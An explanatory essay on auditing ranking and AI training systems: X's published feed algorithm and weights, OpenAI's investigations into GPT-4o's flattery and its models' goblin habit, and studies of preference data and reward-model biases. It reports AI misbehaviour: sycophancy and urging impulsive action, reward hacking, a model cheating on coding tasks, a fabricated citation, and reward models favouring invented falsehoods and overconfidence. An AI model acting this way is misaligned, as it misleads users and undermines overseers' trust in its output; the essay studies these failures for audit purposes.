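On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and again every month after that, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The code came out later that month. Its central part is Phoenix, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, an earlier model from Musk's AI company xAI.

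According to xAI's guide to the code, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, posts come from the accounts a user follows and from a worldwide pool that Phoenix searches for posts the user might like. Phoenix then predicts what the user will do with each candidate post, and the system computes a weighted sum of these predictions, as before.

The company says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. The old system had hundreds of these features, which are facts that engineers choose to calculate and feed to the model, such as how often two people have interacted. Phoenix instead learns patterns largely from the user's history of likes, replies and other actions.

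This makes the program shorter and easier to follow, but gives an auditor less information. In 2023 she could read through the features and ask why one of them was the author's party. In 2026 Phoenix might still treat Republican and Democratic authors differently, having learned to from users' behaviour, and she could not see that in the code. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann similarly considers the new release less transparent than it first appears, because earlier versions directly revealed special treatment of Musk and of the parties, while the new one leaves the selection to a model.

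The January release also lacked the weights. The scoring code, quoted in skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring*, multiplies the chance of a like by FAVORITE_WEIGHT and the chance of a reply by REPLY_WEIGHT, but gives no value for either. Readers could see which 18 or so actions counted, but not which of the two posts about the drug would rank higher. The false claim ranks first with the 2023 weights, but if only likes and replies counted, and counted equally, the pharmacist's post would rank first by 0.205 to 0.07.

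On May 15, xAI added a version that outsiders could run from start to finish, with new components for ads and for analysing post content, according to its *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The supplied model was a small demonstration. A machine-written critique, *cross-LLM analysis* (2026), calls the release "audit-shaped without being auditable" because people could inspect the design but not test any claim about the real model's behaviour. xAI's *Phoenix* describes the code as representative of the company's internal model, with some exceptions.

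By then the repository's history listed three sets of changes. Monthly releases would have produced about five, so X does not seem to have kept to Musk's schedule.

### August 2026: the numbers arrive

On August 13 X published the weights it was using and the code for its filters. The release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The marketing agency Foreground Digital copied the full list of weights in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026).

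| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A reply gets 15 extra points if the user and the author follow each other and the post is an original one. Each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004.

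X's ranking code multiplies each action's weight by the probability that the user will take that action, and according to comments in the code, X also sets the weights to allow for how common each action is. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and copying the link adds only 0.02, although its weight is 40 times as large. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, explains why others were therefore wrong to conclude, by dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. The same reasoning applies to the headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, which claims that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like.

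A large weight may mean that X values an action highly, or only that the action is rare. An auditor can't tell which without knowing how often users take each action, and the release doesn't include that information.

The weights are still very useful, because they reveal changes that nobody could have predicted from the January code. With the August weights, the posts about the drug score almost exactly the same, about 0.123 each, mainly because replies now count for much less. This calculation keeps the invented probabilities fixed, whereas a new model would make new predictions. Early in December a like was worth 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on each release by a user called Mick. If the other weights in the example had stayed the same, the pharmacist's post would now win by 0.164 to 0.132.

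Mick also reports that the penalty for a predicted click on "not interested" rose in four steps from 43.2 in August to 55.72, and concludes that such clicks now count more against a post. That is true in absolute terms, but only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of the feed. Relative to likes, X slightly reduced the penalty, from the equivalent of 86 likes in August to 79 in December.

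X then adjusts the sum in several ways. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score. Separate rules can then remove a post altogether, and they are stricter for accounts the user doesn't follow. JOPR counts 26 checks that don't apply if the user follows the author. One filter uses a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much as possible, which also produces more false alarms. A sound medical post could therefore score well and still reach only the author's followers.

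Updates have continued, and Mick's latest covers 211 files, but the release remains incomplete. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August code, lists omissions including Phoenix's trained parameters, the method for assembling a user's history, several filter cutoffs, and the prompts for Grox, the component that analyses posts. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October Musk announced new models of viewing time but did not disclose how strongly they would influence the feed.

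Such omissions matter for a new rule against begging for replies. Grok labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and in X's code, the system then ignores predicted replies when it ranks those posts. This could remove much of the reward for starting a pointless argument. But Mick found that the final switch for the rule isn't public, and guesses that it is on. An auditor would also need Grok's instructions and a sample of its decisions, because Grok might mislabel a sincere question about a drug's side effects as begging for replies.

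### Whether this counts as transparency

After the January release, Musk admitted that the algorithm was "dumb" but said that people could at least watch X try to improve it, and that no other social media company allowed this. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) also describes X as the only major network to publish parts of its recommendation code. Facebook's weights became public only because an employee copied them.

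In August X argued more specifically that it wanted people to be able to find out for themselves whether it was limiting their reach, whether the system was fair and why they saw a particular post. Keith Coleman, its head of product, pointed out that outsiders could even run some of the systems. X also began offering some users a report on labels that might reduce their visibility, and in September extended the report to cover restrictions demanded by governments, according to Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications*.

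The researchers Engadget interviewed about the January code were unimpressed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted", and the article's overall conclusion was that the release would not help people understand how X works. Judging by that release, Thickstun was right. The August code resolves part of the objection, since anyone can now do the arithmetic above, but it does not resolve the part about the model.

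X gave some outside researchers early access in August, and they trained and ran Phoenix's scoring system themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). This shows that the code works, but it reveals little about the predictions X's own copy makes, because those also depend on the data it was trained on.

Outsiders also can't confirm that X's servers run the published code. A complete fake is unlikely, because the frequent updates would make it tedious to maintain, but a single changed setting would be easy to hide. A regulator with access to the servers could compare the published code with the code they run, and X already faces proceedings in Europe.

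### What experiments on the feed found

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied X's feed without relying on the published code. They recruited about 800 Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the code's first release. For each user, they collected the ten posts the algorithm put first and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked users what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

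Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological list. 46% of the algorithm's political posts were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38% in the chronological list. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but they did not prefer its political posts.

The 2023 weights, which count a reply 27 times as much as a like, may explain the difference. If angry political posts draw replies, the formula will favour them whether or not people enjoy them. Reading the formula could not have revealed that the difference was about ten percentage points, or that users were content with the algorithm's other choices. The survey measured both, but it could not show that replies were responsible. The algorithm's list also included posts from strangers, which the chronological list did not, and that alone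 might account for some of the anger.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured posts that users already agreed with. Replacing engagement with stated preferences would therefore swap one proxy for another with a different flaw. The problem they found seems to have lasted, since Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which concludes that the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

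A field experiment can also measure how a feed affects people over time. In 2023 Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and published the results in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026). Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more active, and their opinions became more conservative on some subjects, such as policy priorities, the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, possibly in part because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. The experiment found no significant effect on party identification or on how warmly people felt about each side.

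The same study found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. None of the 2023 weights refers specifically to politics or news organisations, so nobody could have predicted this by reading them. The cause could be that conservative posts drew more replies, that the models had learned to predict more engagement for them, or that someone at the company had intervened. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

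Researchers can reorder X's feed without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing more or less of this material shifted people's feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that the order of posts matters, but the effect may fade or grow over a longer period, and the extension could only rearrange posts that X had already selected.

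None of these methods can test whether changing the weight on replies would make the anger go away. X could run that test on a small share of its users with the model it actually uses.

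## OpenAI's flattery and goblin investigations

A developer that notices odd behaviour in its model can look for the cause in the training records. OpenAI has published two such investigations, one in spring 2025 into why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and one in April 2026 into why its models kept mentioning goblins. Both times, the company traced the behaviour at least partly to a reward signal, a score used in training to make similar outputs more or less likely.

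### The update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that it praised everything. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that the idea "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

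*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People ask ChatGPT to judge their plans and beliefs, and this version rated them too highly.

### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers written by people or other models, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave.

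The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had limited flattery. It hasn't said what the primary signal measures or how much weight any signal had.

An invented example shows how a reasonable addition could do this. A user wants to leave her job to open a café. A candid answer points out that she has no customers, and a flattering one admires her courage. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, then

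candid answer's lead = (1 − w)(0.8 − 0.6) + w(0.5 − 0.8) = 0.2 − 0.5w

The candid answer has the higher total score until w reaches 0.4, and above that the flattering one does. The candid answer's lead on the primary signal doesn't change, but that signal has less weight in the total.

OpenAI also wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually. Suppose the candid answer starts with a lead of 0.20 and three changes each cut it by 0.08. An engineer who tested the changes separately would approve them all, because each alone leaves a lead of 0.12, but together they produce a deficit of 0.04.

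The evidence for this explanation is thin. OpenAI published it a week after the release and called it an early assessment. The company had seen some cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which teams inside the company concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Training the same model again without the thumbs signal would test the explanation, but OpenAI has not reported doing so.

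The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, also flattered users. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT annoying. A reward signal introduced in April can't explain flattery that began in March. User feedback may have contributed earlier in some other form, because OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches models to apply the Model Spec. Alternatively, the March version's flattery may have had a different cause that nobody has published.

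### What the tests showed

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as maths, coding and chat. The results for the new version, which staff called HH, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving HH to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

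The A/B test was a weak check on this update. One of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just added to the reward. OpenAI was therefore "teaching to the test", as Oard said Google did with its IS score. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage, didn't rely on that feedback, but people who enjoy flattery may well choose the flattering answer and come back more often.

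Later experiments support that suspicion. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots' habits, describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated people's behaviour made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. A satisfaction test could therefore favour the more harmful version of an assistant.

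The review also covers an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they agreed with false beliefs more often, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. OpenAI's offline evaluations could have missed such a decline. The two experiments make OpenAI's account more believable, but they don't confirm it because neither tested the April update.

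Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how much the testers understood. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some experts were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said HH was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy in the channel but didn't name it in its formal feedback. The dated messages would show whether OpenAI overlooked the problem or launched despite knowing about it, which would be more serious.

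The launch decision was also a form of optimisation. Engineers had made many versions of the model, and a handful of them reached the A/B test. If those few were equally clever and differed mainly in how much they flattered, a test of what users like would select the most flattering one, even if no reward signal had included users' approval. By then the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company's spokeswoman said that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which is often true, but the return rate doesn't separate useful answers from pleasing ones.

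### Whether an auditor would have objected

An auditor who had received the list of reward signals in early April 2025 would have had good reason to worry about the one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, Sharma and colleagues had shown in 2023 that people often prefer answers that match their own views, and that training on such preferences can make models less truthful. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against flattery, so the auditor could have asked which reward enforced that rule and whether the new signal worked against it.

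She probably wouldn't have demanded that OpenAI drop the signal. It is sensible to reward a chatbot partly on users' opinions, and OpenAI fairly points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's list of rewards would also have shown her a primary signal that seemed to keep flattery under control.

She might have been falsely reassured even by the exact weights, because a signal's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. In another invented example, the primary signal has 80% of the weight but scores nearly every acceptable answer between 0.80 and 0.82. User feedback has 20% of the weight, and its scores range from 0.3 to 0.9. Among those answers, the primary signal can change the total by at most 0.016 and user feedback by at most 0.12, so feedback would decide most comparisons.

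To find this out, the auditor would have had to score answers with the reward signals. She could have taken a few hundred answers, added unearned praise to a copy of each, and scored both versions with the old and new combinations of signals. If the new combination scored the copies higher than the originals, she would have had a concrete objection before anyone trained the model.

Testing the finished model would also have revealed the flattery, without access to the rewards. ChatGPT's users noticed it within a day or so without any documents, but they couldn't have identified the cause. When the system prompt changed on Sunday night, some of the flattery disappeared, and an outsider could easily have blamed the old prompt, even though the model and its training hadn't changed since Saturday.

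### The rise of the goblins

The other investigation concerned ChatGPT's habit of using creatures as metaphors. Examples in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) include "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming. "Goblin" may still have been rare after the increase, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate.

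After GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI looked at which conversations the goblins came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". To compare the rates, let N be the total number of responses and M the total number of mentions:

- Nerdy: 0.667M / 0.025N = 26.7 × M/N
- All other responses: 0.333M / 0.975N = 0.342 × M/N

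The first rate is about 78 times the second, so Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. The figures count every mention, so a few responses with many mentions would raise the ratio.

This narrowed OpenAI's search, but training was not the only possible explanation. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games. The personality's system prompt also instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead it to mention goblins without any special training. OpenAI suspected training because the mentions had increased from one model to the next.

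### Comparing rewards in pairs

OpenAI had outputs from its models' reinforcement learning and could compare how the reward signals scored them. It used Codex, its coding agent, for the comparison, which works like this:

1. Take one task from the training data, for which the model has written several outputs.
2. Separate the outputs that contain "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that contain neither.
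3. Subtract the average reward of the outputs without the words from the average reward of those with them. The result is the uplift.
4. Repeat this for other tasks and datasets, and for each reward signal.

One signal stood out, the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

The outputs have to come from the same task because some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high rewards. Suppose outputs for playful tasks always earn 8 points and answers to legal questions always earn 5, with or without goblins. If 90% of the goblin outputs and 50% of the others come from playful tasks, and the rest answer legal questions, the goblin outputs average 7.7 points and the others 6.5. The 1.2-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks, since the uplift within each task is zero.

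How convincing 76.2% is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give. The smallest number that could produce this percentage is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If goblins had no effect on the reward, and the datasets were independent, each would have an even chance of showing a positive uplift, and the chance of 16 or more out of 21 would be about 1.3%. Had OpenAI checked 20 such signals, the chance of at least one reaching this result by luck would have been nearly one in four. But the Nerdy personality was already the main suspect, and its signal was unlikely to be the one that stood out by chance. The same percentage from more than 21 datasets would be stronger evidence.

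OpenAI also doesn't give the average size of the uplift. Even a small uplift could have had a large effect, because training applies it repeatedly. If each round multiplied the odds of "goblin" appearing in an output by 1.1, fifty rounds would multiply them by about 117, and a word that had appeared in one output in 10,000 would appear in more than one in 100.

A positive uplift doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have been higher for that reason. Changing only "goblin" to "nuisance" in an output and scoring it again would test this. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or explain why outputs with creatures scored higher. It also doesn't disclose whether people or another model supplied the scores. Mother Jones mentions human evaluators, but OpenAI's post does not.

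If the reward favoured whimsy in general, rather than creature words in particular, banning a few creatures would only lead the model to use other whimsical words. OpenAI removed the whole reward signal, which addresses either possibility.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of goblin mentions occurred without it. The company therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For instance, the rate might rise from 1% to 4% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Mentions would still be 100 times as common in the Nerdy personality, so their concentration there is compatible with mentions increasing everywhere.

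OpenAI offers two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning doesn't reliably confine a habit to the setting that rewarded it. The second is a feedback loop in which playful answers that happen to mention goblins earn high rewards, so the model mentions goblins more often later in training. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them imitates the goblins in them even without a reward for playfulness.

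When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins, as well as a surplus of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most references to frogs were legitimate. The search shows that the data contained these creatures, but not how much of the model's habit of mentioning them came from that data. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to train one model with those examples and another without them.

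*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment on small open models. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to mention goblins, each time under a different system prompt, one of which was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Models that learned the habit only under a persona prompt mentioned goblins, on average, in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% under others. When models first learned the habit with no system prompt and then again under the persona, the rates were 72.8% under the persona prompt and 68.0% under others.

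Part of the second result is unsurprising, since the first stage alone had already brought the rate under other prompts to about 46%. But the persona training then added roughly 22 points under those prompts, although it had added almost nothing when used on its own. Zhao and colleagues think models have a default persona that influences all the others, and that a habit spreads when training changes the default.

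Their results fit OpenAI's feedback loop fairly well. If a model had learned to mention goblins only in a nerdy setting, the habit might have stayed there, but once goblins were in examples used for ordinary conversation, later nerdy training could strengthen the habit everywhere. The experiment can't confirm that this happened in ChatGPT, because the models were much smaller and learned by imitation instead of reward. With reward, a habit may spread without reused examples. In another of their experiments, a model learned through reinforcement to cheat on coding tasks under a programmer's prompt. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

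The same goblin examples under the same persona prompt had almost no effect on other conversations in one model and a large effect in another, because the two models were trained in a different order. To predict which effect to expect, an auditor would have needed to know the order of training as well as the complete list of training data.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often afterward. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

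OpenAI's staff noticed this when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant. Outsiders learned of the instruction before they knew the reason for it, because OpenAI had posted it on GitHub in Codex's public code, as reported in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

GPT-5.5 had no Nerdy personality, so an auditor who examined only that model's features would have had no reason to ask about one. The useful record would have been a history of each fine-tuning example, showing which model wrote it, under what prompt, and which rewards had favoured it. With such a history, OpenAI could have traced an example containing a goblin directly to the Nerdy reward. Its post doesn't mention one, and describes a search for words like "goblin".

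The added instruction would also have complicated an output audit. A tester who saw few goblins in Codex's output could not have told whether the model no longer tended to mention them or the instruction was suppressing them. Unusually, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone could compare outputs with and without it.

### What reading the specifications could not reveal

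The stated purpose of the Nerdy reward was to encourage a personality. OpenAI published only parts of that personality's prompt, which call for enthusiasm about truth, critical thinking and "playful use of language" and don't mention creatures. A sharp reader might have predicted tiresome jokes from them, but not references to goblins. By contrast, a reader who knew the research on flattery could have guessed that the thumbs signal would make the model more flattering.

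An audit that only compared OpenAI's written aims with its public promises would probably have passed both systems, because the faults were in how the rewards scored real answers. One set of documents discouraged flattery and the other asked for playful language, and neither misrepresented what OpenAI wanted.

Running the Nerdy reward would not have been enough either, because someone had to think of checking for goblins. An auditor could automate the paired comparison and apply it to every word in the outputs. But testing 50,000 words with a 1.3% false-alarm rate would flag about 650 by chance, along with many that the reward did favour but nobody minds. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but the auditor would still have to judge which of the remaining words were a problem. At OpenAI, that judgement came from users and employees who found the goblins annoying.

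Both investigations therefore began with outputs, and OpenAI used its internal records to explain what people had already seen. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on the fault being visible. An unwanted goblin in an answer is easy to notice, but a reward that made medical answers slightly too confident might produce no complaints, because each answer would look normal to its reader.

OpenAI also ran both investigations itself. It chose the questions, had sole access to the scores and decided what to publish. Interviews with employees provide a partial check on its account of the flattery case, and they differ from that account on the point where the company had the most to lose. Nobody outside the company has checked the goblin figures, though OpenAI had little to gain by distorting a story that mostly made it look foolish.

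*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models sooner, even before explaining or fixing it. The first six reports included one about a model that made up a citation. Earlier disclosure would have helped with the goblins, which OpenAI first measured in November 2025 and explained publicly more than five months later. An outside researcher who knew about them in November could have started counting them, though only OpenAI could have looked up the rewards.

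## Audits of preference data and scoring rubrics

OpenAI could trace the goblins in its models' output to a reward because it had the scores. Outside researchers can do similar work when the preference data, the reward model or the rubric is public. Preference data records which of two answers a rater chose. Several large preference datasets are free to download, as are many reward models trained on them.

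### What the votes contain

Anthropic released one of the first of these datasets, "helpful and harmless" (HH), in 2022. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) reread 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% contained what the label suggests, a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

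Anthropic gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm and required them to pick one of the two answers even if both were bad. A crowdworker choosing between an abusive answer and a nonsensical one could sensibly pick the nonsense, but a reward model trained on such choices may learn to reward nonsense. By the time of the audit, developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

Reading thousands of conversations is slow, and readers tend to find what they are looking for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, automated the search without deciding in advance which features of an answer might matter. Their method has three steps:

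1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference with 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it describe the feature in words, such as "refuses user's request". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
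3. Estimate how well each feature predicts the raters' choices, with the difference in length held constant.

The third step uses the formula

P(rater picks A) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, z is the strength of the feature in A compared with B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers turn β into a more readable number, the change in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature.

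The first two steps show what a dataset can measure, and they don't use the votes. Raters can only express a preference about something that differs between the two answers. If both answers in every pair cited their sources, no number of votes could show whether raters care about sources.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

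| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations about contested subjects | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
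| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The HH result is the most worrying for the quality of information. A model can satisfy raters who dislike uncertainty by knowing more or by never admitting that it doesn't know. Hiding ignorance is much easier to learn, and earlier research found that training on HH makes models more overconfident.

The results suggest that mixing datasets, as developers often do, can train a model on contradictory preferences. Reddit users liked flippant jokes, but HH raters did not. A model trained on both may have no clear habit, or its habit may depend on which dataset was larger.

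On LMArena, answers with a strong refusal feature were mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, and visitors overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe alternative. A reward model trained on the votes picked the right answer to only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, its accuracy on those questions rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other subjects. Testing only the finished reward model could have shown that it was unsafe, but not which votes were responsible.

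The features predict votes but may not cause them. For example, the votes against answers that mention sustainability are unlikely to reflect hostility to the environment, because three quarters of the raters placed themselves on the political left or centre. The pairs suggest that these answers brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. A reward model might still learn to mark down answers that discuss sustainability even where it is relevant.

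Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their method can therefore show that raters like confident answers, but experts still need to check the facts to determine whether raters like accurate ones.

### How much the principles leave to the rater

The principles a company publishes for its raters may leave many cases unsettled. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how many, using 21 principles such as being helpful and rejecting conspiracy theories. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair fitted each principle better, or that neither did. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, conflict if principles favour different answers, and indifference if no principle favours either.

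| | HH (harmlessness part) | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |

In about half of the HH pairs, the rater had to decide without clear guidance from the principles. Indifference was much more common than conflict, so ranking the principles by importance would settle only a minority of these pairs. Adding principles would reduce indifference but probably create new conflicts.

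Raters also went against the consensus in 28.9% of the HH pairs that had one, and in 14.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, which is a little harsh because the HH raters had never seen these principles and the consensus is only GPT-4o's reading of them. When asked which answer was better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against the consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of the HH pairs, so some of the raters' disagreement may be with GPT-4o's reading rather than with the principles. But the raters disagreed with the consensus two to three times as often as those models.

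When principles conflict, raters' votes show which ones they put first. Buyl and colleagues counted how often raters favored each principle over each of the others and calculated a ranking from the counts, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. To compare two rankings, they measured the share of principle pairs that appear in opposite order. Two reward models trained on the HH votes differed from the raters on 14% and 21% of pairs. The language models trained with those reward models differed from the raters on 71% and 44%, about the same as before that training (69% and 39%).

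So an auditor who had approved the votes and the reward model would have learned little about how the final model ranks the principles. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers asked the language models to compare answers rather than write them. The first model contradicted the consensus about two thirds of the time even before this training, so it may just have been bad at comparing answers.

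### Scoring pairs that differ in one way

A reward model can acquire preferences that its raters did not have. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, looked for them in Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a major ranking of reward models. A language model looked at answers and their scores and suggested features that might raise the score. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The strength of a bias is the average difference

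R(answer with the feature) − R(answer without it)

The researchers counted a feature as a bias if this number was positive and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the version with the feature less than half the time. The search kept the most promising features, tried variations on them and tested again.

Unlike OpenAI's goblin comparison, this search needs no complaint to start from, and it tests each feature by adding or removing it.

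The search found by accident that putting three spaces between words raised the score of answers about politics. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model suggested spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. Someone reading the preference data would probably not have thought to check for this.

The researchers also asked about events that had never happened and added specific, plausible falsehoods to the answers. The additions raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a 93% chance that a rater would pick the embellished answer. Claude picked it only 15.6% of the time.

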